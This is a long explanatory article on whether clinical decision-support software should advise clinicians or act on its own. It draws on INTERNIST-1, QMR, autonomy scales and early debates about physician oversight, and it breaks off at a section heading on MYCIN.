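# Decision support versus autonomy in clinical systems

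## What separates a clinical system that advises from one that acts?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. One familiar kind warns a doctor that a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes, and another estimates the risk that a patient on the ward is developing sepsis. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* traces the computer-based versions to the 1970s. In the traditional design it describes, the software matches a patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation to the clinician, who decides. Most builders of such software have held ever since that it should leave the decision to the clinician. Newer software, which can read a scan or write a fluent answer to a clinical question, has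 reopened the debate over whether it should.

In assistive use, the software advises and a clinician makes the decision before anything happens to the patient. In autonomous use, the software's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. The terms describe how software is used, so one product can fall under either. For example, a program that grades photographs of the retina is used assistively if an eye specialist looks at every photograph before telling the patient anything, and autonomously if its grade alone determines whether the patient gets a referral. Autonomous use still involves people, since someone chose the program and someone may review its results at the end of the month, but nobody looks at the patient's photograph before the grade takes effect.

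The manufacturer formally defines whether a system advises or acts in a statement of intended use, which sets out the purpose, users, patients and setting for which the system is built and judged. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European device law uses the stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives one, although the software's real influence depends on how people behave. When a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it, a system labelled as assistive operates almost autonomously.

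### Open loop and closed loop

Intensive-care doctors often make the same distinction using the word "loop". Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki (2011), in *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children*, give the example of a rule for a ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient who cannot. The rule is to increase the oxygen in the inhaled gas by 10% if the oxygen saturation of the blood is below 88%. In an open loop, this appears on a screen as a recommendation that a caregiver can accept or reject, while in a closed loop the ventilator changes its own setting. Jouvet and colleagues use the term "decision support" only for software whose rules are all open-loop. They call a system closed-loop if at least one of its rules is closed-loop, though they admit this cut-off is arbitrary.

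Even this rule needs many additions before anyone could sensibly close the loop. Someone has to specify how often the oxygen may change, what happens when the patient is already breathing pure oxygen and the saturation is still low, and how to handle false readings. A nurse who sees the bare recommendation supplies all this without much thought, but a closed-loop system needs it written down. Jouvet and colleagues describe some of the usual substitutes for the nurse, such as keeping the software within the ventilator's alarm limits and using stop rules to interrupt the loop when, for instance, the input data disappear. Developers usually begin with the loop open and close it for some rules after extensive testing.

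Turning a clinical system that advises into one that acts can take very little engineering. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reviews ten systems for managing patients' fluids. A complete system has a sensor, such as a blood pressure monitor, a controller that calculates the dose, and an actuator, such as an infusion pump. If the pump isn't connected to the controller and a nurse sets the rate by hand, the system is decision support. If everything is connected but a clinician must approve each change, it is a "provider-in-loop" system. The controller's algorithm can be virtually the same whether the system advises or acts, so connecting the pump or removing the approval step is enough to make it autonomous. Clinicians still chose the target for all ten systems.

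Clinical systems that advise and those that act differ much more in the consequences of a mistake than in their engineering. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* makes this point about closed-loop nerve stimulators, where a model error can directly alter the patient's therapy.

In writing on decision support, "open loop" means that a person carries out the system's advice, and "closed loop" means that the machine does. Control engineers use the terms differently, which causes some confusion. To them, an open loop is one without feedback. *Cancer theragnostics* uses the term this way for drug delivery systems that release a drug without measuring its level in the patient. Such a system can be open-loop in the engineering sense and still run without a clinician.

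### An antibiotic adviser in four versions

Suppose a hospital wants software to help its doctors choose antibiotics. One of its patients is a seventy-year-old woman with pneumonia and poor kidney function. The software can read her electronic record, and the hospital could install any of four versions of it.

The guideline version opens the hospital's guidance on pneumonia in patients with poor kidney function and leaves the rest to the doctor. The ranking version goes through the woman's record and lists five drugs with doses, best first. The single-drug version shows only amoxicillin at a stated dose, with buttons to accept or refuse it. The ordering version sends the same order straight to the pharmacy.

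Now suppose that this woman once had a dangerous reaction to penicillin at another hospital, and nobody copied that into her notes. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so it could cause another one.

| Version | Who decides | Who can stop the wrong drug | Who has the first chance to see the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The doctor, who works out drug and dose | The doctor, by choosing something else | The doctor, while writing the prescription |
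| Ranking | The doctor, starting from the software's list | The doctor, by going further down the list | The doctor, while comparing the drugs |
| Single-drug | The doctor, by accepting or refusing | The doctor, by refusing | The doctor, if she checks before accepting |
| Ordering | The software | A pharmacist or nurse, or a doctor who spots the order in time | Whoever handles the order next, or the patient |

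The guideline, ranking and single-drug versions are all in assistive use, but they require quite different things of the doctor. With only the guidance, she has to build the prescription herself, and she will probably ask about allergies on the way. The ranked list still shows a drug that isn't a penicillin a line or two down, so she can find an alternative at a glance. The single-drug version shows no alternatives, so to refuse she needs a reason and then an idea of her own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has also addressed single recommendations. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA's new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), attaches conditions to the agency's leniency towards software that offers only one.

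The single-drug version and the ordering version might show the same words on the screen, but they differ in what happens if the doctor does nothing. If an emergency calls the doctor away, the single-drug version does nothing and the patient waits. The ordering version treats her, in this case with a drug that could kill her. Waiting is also risky because untreated pneumonia gets worse, and on the many days when the record is right, the ordering version gets the drug to the patient sooner. Pharmacists and nurses check prescriptions with either version, but with the ordering version they are the first people to do so.

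A designer could have the ordering software announce each order and wait ten minutes for a veto. This is level 6 on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies to medicine. At level 5, which is assistive use, the machine acts if the user approves. At level 6 the user has a set time to veto the action, and at level 10 the machine acts without telling the user. Level 6 is harder to classify than level 5 because the use is autonomous if nobody was looking during the time allowed for a veto.

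### Three kinds of software

Any of the four versions could run on hand-written rules, on a model learned from data, or on a language model.

The earliest systems used hand-written rules. In this approach, which Denecke and Baudoin (2022) call "knowledge-based" in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems*, developers ask experts what they know and how they use it to solve problems, then write the answers into the software. In the antibiotic adviser, one rule might halve the dose of a certain drug when kidney function falls below a certain level. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, worked this way and could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. People can read such rules and dispute them, but the rules contain only what the experts thought of. Denecke and Baudoin say enthusiasm for early systems faded partly because the systems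 could not discover unknown relationships.

To build a model from data, developers give a learning algorithm thousands of past cases with known answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers reasonably well. The output is usually just a category or a probability. van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...*, gives the example of a tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, so that the doctor can weigh the classification against the original image. An antibiotic adviser of this kind might learn from the laboratory's old cultures how likely a patient's bacteria are to resist each drug, and rank the drugs accordingly. No expert wrote down the relationship between the cultures and resistance, and a doctor who inspected the model would find many numbers but little reasoning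 she could dispute.

Language models also learn from data, but their data are enormous quantities of text, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. This makes them far less narrow. A doctor can ask questions that no developer listed in advance, and how she asks shapes the form of the answer. If she asks for the options, the model works like the ranking version of the antibiotic adviser, and if she then asks which drug to give, the same software works like the single-drug version. If it were connected to the hospital's ordering system, it could also work like the ordering version. Some products narrow the model again. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof Valmed, which in 2025 became the first language model to receive European certification as a medical device. It searches a curated database of guidelines and published literature and uses a version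 of ChatGPT to answer from what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

### A scale of autonomy, and what it hides

Several groups have tried to put these differences on one scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the codes US insurers use to track and pay for medical services. Since 2022, AMA's *CPT Appendix S* has sorted the software in those codes into classes. The code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, which also reports a 2026 revision of the scale.

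The revised scale has three classes, and the top one has three levels:

- **Assistive** software supplies clinically relevant data. It derives no score or category and draws no conclusion, and a physician must interpret the output.
- **Augmentative** software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, and leaves the conclusion to the physician.
- **Autonomous** software draws the conclusion itself. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II an action is on its way, and the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel it. At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

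By this scale, the single-drug version of the antibiotic adviser looks autonomous, at Level I, even though its use is assistive, since no drug reaches the patient until a doctor accepts it. The rating makes more sense given the scale's purpose. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* that CPT codes describe a physician's work, and that the appendix was meant to describe the machine's work in relation to it. Software that interprets the data and reaches a conclusion has done part of a physician's former job, whoever signs the order afterwards. That is sensible to measure when setting a fee, but much less useful for finding out whether anyone will ask about the allergy.

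Other scales classify systems differently. Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera (2023), in *Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems*, call a system assistive if clinicians must confirm or approve what it produces. They looked at 62 studies of AI in clinical settings from 2021 and 2022, and 65% of the systems were assistive. They also recorded which stage of the work the software took over, and in 39 of the 62 it was the selection of a decision. A single number can't show both which stage a system takes over and whether a clinician must approve the result.

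Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation can apply separately to gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, so a system can be high on one and low on another. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) describes a robot that guides a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved. The robot does much of the procedure but makes none of the final decisions. An antibiotic adviser that recommends a single drug makes the selection but carries out nothing. Because functions can differ in this way, Shujaat's scale grades each function of a device separately. It puts the important step at Level 3, where software begins to execute tasks, though nobody has yet tested the scale empirically.

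Whether a system advises or acts can differ from patient to patient. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic systems that classify images by themselves and show a health professional only the borderline ones. These systems work autonomously in the clear cases, while a human decides the borderline ones.

A list of a system's functions also doesn't establish who is accountable for the result. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend assigning autonomy task by task and reporting clearly what the human does, what the robot can do, how problems reach a person and how mature the evidence is. They also want a clear account of who started a task, who stepped in when it went wrong and who remained accountable. Two hospitals could run the ordering version of the antibiotic adviser with identical settings, at the same level of the AMA's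 scale, and still assign responsibility differently. One might hold the doctor on duty responsible for every order that goes out, while the other might give that responsibility to the pharmacy, with a named pharmacist who has time set aside for it.

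## Why did early researchers hold that the software should advise and the clinician decide?

Much of the case for assistive use comes from a team that began with a more ambitious goal. In the early 1970s Jack Myers, who had just stepped down as chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, set out with the computer scientist Harry Pople to build a program that could diagnose illness across all of internal medicine. Other good doctors brought Myers their most baffling cases. "Pople knew nothing about medicine and I knew nothing about computer science," Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*. They began with published hospital cases, which Myers worked through one small step at a time while Pople studied his reasoning. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student and later wrote much of the argument for keeping such programs in an advisory role.

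The program they built, INTERNIST-1, used hand-written knowledge. They formed their views by watching where it went wrong.

### How INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a store of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. A finding could be a symptom, a physical sign, a test result or a fact such as the patient's age. Each disease had a profile listing the findings that doctors had reported in patients with it. The collection had taken 15 person-years to build.

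The program relied mainly on three numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was a rating of how strongly a finding points to a disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, was a rating of how often patients with the disease have the finding. These two ratings can differ a lot for the same finding. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, have a fever, so fever has a frequency of 4 in that disease's profile. Its evoking strength is 0 because so many other illnesses cause fever too. Import, from 1 to 5, was a rating of how much a finding needs an explanation in any patient, regardless of the disease.

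INTERNIST-1 turned these numbers into points. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it could explain. It lost points for each finding it usually causes that the patient did not have, and for each finding the patient had that was not in the disease's profile.

| Value | Evoking strength (finding present and explained) | Frequency (finding expected but absent) | Import (finding present but unexplained) |
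|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, a poor appetite, a long history of alcoholism and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, but no fever. The points below for alcoholic hepatitis come from the team's published profile, and those for viral hepatitis are made up for comparison.

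| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Viral hepatitis (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | +4 | +10 |
| Poor appetite | +1 | +4 |
| Long-term alcoholism | +10 | −6 (unexplained) |
| Spider-shaped vessels | +10 | −10 (unexplained) |
| No fever | −15 | −7 |
| **Total** | **10** | **−9** |

Alcoholic hepatitis leads viral hepatitis by 19 points. Before acting on a lead, the program checked whether the two diseases were competing. It treated them as competing if the findings one left unexplained were a subset of the findings the other left unexplained. Here the two compete, because alcoholic hepatitis explains every finding and adding viral hepatitis would explain nothing more. If each had explained something the other couldn't, the program would have allowed for the patient having both.

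INTERNIST-1 settled on a diagnosis only when it led its nearest rival by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. With alcoholic hepatitis 19 points ahead of viral hepatitis, the program would ask questions to widen the gap, starting with the patient's history and leaving expensive or invasive tests until last. Suppose a liver biopsy eventually showed both Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside damaged liver cells, and a build-up of white blood cells called neutrophils. Each finding has an evoking strength of 3 for alcoholic hepatitis, which adds 20 points. If viral hepatitis could explain neither finding, and each had an import of 4, it would lose 20 points for each. The lead would then be 99, enough for the program to diagnose alcoholic hepatitis.

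The program then set aside every finding that the disease it had just identified could explain and started again on the rest, giving bonus points to diseases linked to that one. If it ran out of useful questions before any disease was far enough ahead, it showed the ranked list and a message that it could not resolve the case. This was an early form of deferral, in which a system declines to answer and leaves the case to a human. However, the program could not withdraw a conclusion that later evidence contradicted.

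### A test on nineteen hard cases

The team tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital's case conferences, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. In these conferences, an invited doctor, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the answer. The program received only the findings available to the discussant. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

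| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's own clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, but only as the top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, against 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the discussants. That is remarkable for simple arithmetic on a list of findings. It was right in seven instances where the clinicians or the discussant had been wrong, and it named slightly fewer diseases the patients didn't have.

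The comparison makes the program look better than it was, though. The team had screened 42 cases and excluded any with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, since INTERNIST-1 could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for. That was reasonable for a test of its reasoning, but patients in practice would not be screened this way. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, the chance that it covered all three diagnoses of a patient with three would be about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

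INTERNIST-1's makers seem to have worried more about the kinds of mistakes it made than about the number. In six instances the program attributed a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and low potassium in the blood. Low potassium can help to bring on the encephalopathy, so a doctor would want to know what was lowering it. Because low potassium was on the program's profile for encephalopathy, INTERNIST-1 treated it as explained and stopped searching for a cause. In another case it could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on the stomach, and diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. Its makers concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

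### Why its makers gave up the oracle

Several years later, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that few if any such programs yet had an active role as consultants to physicians.

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blame the ambition of the early designs, including their own. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for a diagnosis. The model was slow. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a typical case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time. The doctor had to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary, type it in and watch the program work. Only people with an account on a particular computer at Stanford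 could run it.

The oracle also solved a problem that doctors rarely have. The team came to realise that a doctor with a difficult case has usually worked out a good part of it and is stuck on something specific. She might want to know which diseases resemble gout, or whether one disease could account for two odd findings. The oracle instead made her start from the beginning and answered a different question.

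The group split over what to do next. Pople wanted to repair the reasoning by building a successor, CADUCEUS, that could represent time, anatomy and severity. Myers worked out what this would require of the knowledge base and decided against it. He said he had already spent a person-decade on the existing one and did not have another person-century left. He and Miller kept the knowledge base as it was and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools around it for the new personal computers.

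At its simplest, QMR was an electronic textbook. A doctor could ask for the most common findings in a disease, or for the diseases that predispose someone to a heart attack, and get a list within seconds. An intermediate level combined pieces of the knowledge base. Given fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Doctors could still run a full INTERNIST-style consultation. According to Miller, the central idea was that the intelligent user was the most important component of the process.

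A company began selling QMR in the 1990s, but sales eventually faltered and the program is no longer on the market. Miller suspects that users had too little training. When the team demonstrated QMR to physicians, many expected functions it lacked and overlooked functions it had. Even very capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. Abandoning the oracle approach eliminated the 90-minute consultation, but someone still had to learn the software and type in the findings.

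One of QMR's tools reversed the order of a consultation by having the doctor enter her own diagnosis along with the patient's findings. QMR then returned three lists: findings the diagnosis explained, findings it should have produced but hadn't, and things nobody had checked yet that would help confirm it. Software that comments on a clinician's own diagnosis or plan is called a critiquing system. In another such system, Perry Miller's ATTENDING, built at Yale in the early 1980s, the anaesthetist described the patient and proposed an anaesthetic plan, and the program wrote a short commentary on the plan's risks and the alternatives.

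A critiquing version of the antibiotic adviser would wait for the doctor to write her prescription and then point out problems, such as a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor has to think before she sees any advice, which makes it hard for her to get into the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. If the plan is fine, the software has little to add and she loses little time. But a critique starts from the doctor's idea, which is a drawback if she has settled on the wrong disease. QMR's lists might show her that something doesn't fit, but they don't name the disease she hasn't considered.

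### What a program could not know

Miller's experience with the oracle mostly supports the practical conclusion that doctors didn't want one. In a 1990 essay he also argued for what he called the "standard view", that diagnostic programs may be useful adjuncts to human diagnosticians but cannot replace them. He was replying to James Mazoué, who had pointed out how often human diagnosticians err and claimed that collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks. If so, people could collect the data and leave the diagnosis to the machine, an arrangement Mazoué called "human-assisted computer diagnosis".

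Miller thought this misdescribed diagnosis, because doctors don't start with a complete list of findings to match against a disease. In the essay, and again in his history, he describes diagnosis as eliciting "a portion of the patient's life story". That story includes the patient's life before the illness, how the illness has changed it and how the patient understands the illness. The doctor learns it over days or months by asking questions, ordering tests and reconsidering. Sometimes she makes the diagnosis by starting a treatment and seeing whether it helps.

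In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker add that treatment changes the findings, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can separate the steps so neatly. If one disease raises the level of a substance in the blood and another disease, or a drug, lowers it, the test can come back normal in a very sick patient. A program that links each disease with its typical findings will misinterpret such a result, and most hospital patients are already on some treatment.

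Part of this argument concerned the limits of software at the time. INTERNIST-1 could not represent the order of events. In appendicitis, pain often begins around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, might have had fever and pain on the lower right long before any pain near the navel. The program's descriptions of the two differed only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic". Later software can store dates, and INTERNIST-1 itself could already choose the next question. But even with better software, some diagnoses require doing things to a patient, who has to agree to them. That counts against Mazoué's division of labour, because a program that only labels data does only part of the job. It doesn't show that a program allowed to order tests and treatments couldn't do the rest.

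A related argument is that the software has only the information someone enters. INTERNIST-1's users had to describe each patient in its fixed vocabulary, and the program could not use anything they left out. Szolovits and Pauker wrote some years later that the lack of usable clinical data was perhaps the greatest obstacle to decision support. Doctors had to enter their patients' details by hand, usually with a different vocabulary for each program.

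The typing is largely a problem of the past, now that software can read an electronic record or a doctor's free-text notes. The gap between the record and the patient is harder to close. The woman with pneumonia in the antibiotic example had a penicillin allergy that nobody had written down, and a cleverer program reading the same notes would have missed it too. A doctor at the bedside might notice an old medical bracelet or ask her about allergies, though a program could also ask. The New Yorker's *If AI can diagnose patients, what are doctors for?* (2025) finds that chatbots have a similar problem, because they can't examine anyone and they do better when the user emphasises what matters most, which takes training. The argument is therefore strong for a vague illness in a talkative patient, but much weaker for reading a photograph of the retina, where a human specialist may also have little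 else to go on.

The physician Marsden Blois gave probably the most elegant version of the case in a 1980 article on clinical judgement and computers. He pictured diagnosis as a funnel. At the wide end, a patient says she has been feeling tired. Almost anything could be relevant, including her job, her marriage and the way she crossed the room, and the doctor needs ordinary knowledge of the world to tell what is. By the narrow end, the doctor has a well-defined question, such as which of two kidney diseases fits the test results. Blois argued that computers do well at the narrow end and that people are needed at the wide one. It follows that the doctor should begin the diagnosis and call on the software once she has narrowed the problem.

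In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople (1982) considered it a serious flaw that most diagnostic programs required the doctor to know in advance which set of diseases to choose among. Doctors usually need a consultant only when they can't tell what kind of problem they have. INTERNIST-1 was an attempt to help with that by building its shortlist of rival diseases from the findings alone. It could still go wrong in complicated cases because it worked on one shortlist at a time and could not consider the patient as a whole.

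Blois's argument depends more than any of the others on the technology of its time. He was right about programs that had no general knowledge of the world and accepted only listed findings. A language model can take a rambling account of tiredness and a difficult marriage and respond sensibly to both. How well it does so has to be tested, and Blois's funnel is still useful for seeing where problems might arise, but it no longer describes a fixed border between what people and machines can do.

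### Who answers for the decision, and what doctors would accept

Other arguments for the clinician's authority depended little on how capable the program was, and one of these concerned responsibility. Miller discussed the ethical and legal issues of using computer programs in clinical medicine in a 1985 article with the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner and the lawyer Alan Meisel. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug can lose her licence and has to face the patient's family, but a program can't be held to account in any comparable way. If a person has to be responsible for a patient, it seems that person should also make the decision, since it is unfair to blame her for something she had no chance to prevent.

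Better software doesn't weaken this argument at all. An extremely accurate program still can't be struck off. But the argument proves less than its defenders may have wanted. It shows that some person or institution must answer for what happens, and that could be the manufacturer or the hospital that chose the system. No doctor approves each individual result from a hospital's blood analyser, and the laboratory is still responsible for them. To get from "someone must be responsible" to "a clinician must review every case", one needs the further claim that she would catch the errors, which later researchers went on to test. (How the law divides the liability is a separate story.)

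Researchers also had to consider what doctors would accept. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford and 61 were other doctors connected with the university. The doctors rated what a consultation program should be able to do on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores for abilities they thought important.

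| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

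These doctors were willing to forgive a program's mistakes, but they wanted it to give reasons for its advice and did not want it to become the standard for their own work. They accepted most of the eight uses of computers in the survey, 5.5 on average, but were more willing to accept programs that aided their practice than programs that took over things doctors traditionally do themselves. Fear for their jobs doesn't seem to explain this preference, since they thought such programs were unlikely to reduce the need for specialists.

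Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", even an accurate one. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. None of the rated statements mentioned dogmatic advice, so the conclusion rests mainly on the high score for explanation. Nearly half the doctors had no experience with computers, and all of them were predicting their reactions to programs they had mostly never used. Only 41% of the doctors outside the course returned the questionnaire. One result suggests that ignorance doesn't fully explain the demands. Among the doctors who filled in the survey again after the course, learning more about the programs had raised the average demand rating from 0.44 to 0.72.

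The doctors in the survey thought only three of 17 possible effects of consultation programs were likely, and one of these was that patients would blame the program when treatment went wrong. If the doctors were right, a patient could hold the computer responsible even though a doctor was formally in charge of the decision.

Doctors' resistance could justify assistive use only for a time, because a profession's attitudes change. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, note that automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, were among the great successes of 1960s diagnostic computing. These readings became so ordinary that people stopped thinking of them as computer diagnosis. What doctors will accept is also a different question from what is good for patients. A builder in 1981 had good reason to care about acceptance, because an unused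 program helps no patients. But if an autonomous program had clearly saved more lives, the survey would have been a reason to persuade doctors, not a reason to leave the program unused.

### The dissenters

Some people had rejected the advisory role long before Miller defended it. The psychiatrist Keeve Brodman led a Cornell team that tested a computerised diagnostic system on nearly 6,000 outpatients. Greene and Lea report that by 1959 he believed interpreting symptoms correctly could be a wholly logical process, "so completely defined that it can be carried out by a machine".

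Another group at Cornell had a similar hope for diseases of the blood. They fed patient data into an IBM 704 computer, which sorted the symptoms and signs into clusters, and the resulting diagnoses largely matched those in the textbooks. The group imagined that machines would later use new data to revise the textbooks. By 1969 they had conceded that they could promise at most an algorithm for blood diseases that agreed with the existing books. Other early developers found that experts often disagreed about the correct diagnosis, so nobody could say when the computer was right.

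Brodman's claim was only about interpreting symptoms, and someone still had to ask about them. It has held up better than his critics might have expected. INTERNIST-1 interpreted findings using only addition and subtraction, and came within three correct diagnoses of the hospital's clinicians. In 1990, Mazoué in effect made the same claim as Brodman but spelled out the division of labour.

Autonomy also has defenders today. The medical information service epocrates describes a recent article whose four authors expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. Nearly all of their evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks, much as INTERNIST-1's did, and two of them have commercial positions in autonomous care. The models are far stronger now, but the person who writes a case has still already chosen which information to include.

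Lawrence Weed, a physician known for his work on medical records, instead criticized doctors' reliance on their own minds. *Medicine's Missing Foundation for Health Care Reform*, an essay he wrote with his son Lincoln and published on The Health Care Blog, uses the example of a patient with chest pain. The medical literature contains about 100 possible causes, and checking for all of them takes some 440 simple findings from the history, the examination and basic tests. Doctors can't keep all that in their heads, so they ask about whatever occurs to them, guess what the answers mean and use those guesses to decide what to ask next. Different doctors guess differently. The essay calls "clinical judgment" a euphemism for this educated guesswork.

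Weed wanted software to set the list of findings and match the results against every known cause before anyone exercised judgement. Miller worried that the program has only the data the doctor enters. Weed saw this as a reason to rely less on the doctor, because she enters only what she happens to think of. His objection applies to Blois's funnel, where the doctor narrows the possibilities, and to critiquing systems, which offer nothing until she proposes an idea. It also gets stronger as software improves, because human memory doesn't improve with it.

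Weed's remedy has drawbacks that the essay doesn't discuss. Someone has to collect 440 findings from a person in pain. If just 1% of them were positive by mistake, each patient would have about four misleading findings, and in Weed's scheme every positive finding adds at least one disease to the list. Good doctors don't ask about everything, partly to avoid this problem. Weed still left the final choice to the practitioner and the patient rather than the machine. His disagreement with Miller was over who should decide what to ask.

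## What did assistive use require of the software's behaviour?

Miller and Weed both left the final choice to people. This protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software's advice is wrong. She can't redo the software's work every time, because then it would save her no work. She needs to know roughly when to be suspicious, so she can only oversee software whose behaviour she can partly predict.

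Suppose the antibiotic adviser makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and 20 of them are wrong. If all 20 concern the 100 patients with poor kidney function, and the doctors know this, they can work out those 100 prescriptions themselves and accept the other 900 fairly quickly. If the errors follow no visible pattern, the doctors have to check all 1,000 prescriptions, so proper oversight takes ten times as much work even though the error rate is still 2%.

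### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for predictable clinical software may want any of three properties, and they often don't say which. Repeatability means the same input gives the same output. Bounded behaviour means outputs stay within limits specified in advance, even on unusual inputs. Foreseeable error means the user can tell in advance which cases the system is likely to get wrong.

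Software can have any one of these without the other two, as three badly made antibiotic advisers show.

The formula adviser calculates doses with a fixed formula. It is repeatable, so a doctor who enters the same patient twice gets the same dose twice. But if a nurse types a weight of 700 kg instead of 70 kg, the dose comes out ten times too high, and the formula is too complicated for anyone to predict which patients it gets wrong.

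The lottery adviser picks at random from the hospital's approved pneumonia drugs, always at a standard dose. Its behaviour is bounded because it never picks a drug outside that list. But it can pick a different drug for the same patient each time, and the doctor can't predict which patients will get an unsuitable one.

The third adviser's dose adjustment for kidney function is broken. For patients with healthy kidneys, it varies its choice among several suitable drugs. For patients with poor kidney function, the dose could be any number. The hospital has told every doctor about the fault, so the errors are foreseeable, although the output is neither repeatable nor bounded.

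The adviser with the broken adjustment may be the easiest of the three to oversee, though it sounds like the worst, because the doctors can ignore it for kidney patients. The formula adviser would probably do best in a sales demonstration, because anyone can run a case twice and see the same answer. Repeatability is weak reassurance on its own and is mainly useful for getting the other two properties. It lets a tester reproduce an error and find its cause, and it lets a doctor apply what they learn from one patient to the next similar one.

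### INTERNIST-1's stored cases

A program made of hand-written rules normally gives the same output for the same input until someone edits it, and it has to be edited because medical knowledge changes. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1–3% a year. INTERNIST-1 had more than 500 disease profiles with an average of 85 findings each, so keeping it current would have required about 400 to 1,300 changes a year.

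A change to one disease could also upset the diagnosis of another. If the team added a disease with similar findings, the correct diagnosis might no longer have the 90-point lead it needed, and the program could fail to resolve a case it had solved the year before, even though the profile of the patient's actual disease had not changed.

Myers tested each new profile as soon as it was finished, using an obvious case made up from textbook descriptions. Harder cases followed, from published case conferences and local practice. The team named and stored every case, and analysed about 2,000 of them in the project's first two decades. Every two to three years they reran all the "classical" cases to check that changes to the knowledge base hadn't made the program worse at them. Software engineers call this regression testing, and Miller compares it to calibrating a laboratory machine with standard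 reagents.

When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, Myers carried out what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to see whether a gap in the knowledge base was responsible. He filled the gap only if the medical literature supported the new entry, and he would not adjust the knowledge base just to get a test case right. This kept the tests informative, because once developers adjust a program until it passes a set of cases, its score on those cases is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

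Rerunning old cases can only reveal damage to something those cases cover. A harmful change could also go unnoticed for two or three years if no doctor came across it first.

### MYCIN's limits and its explanations

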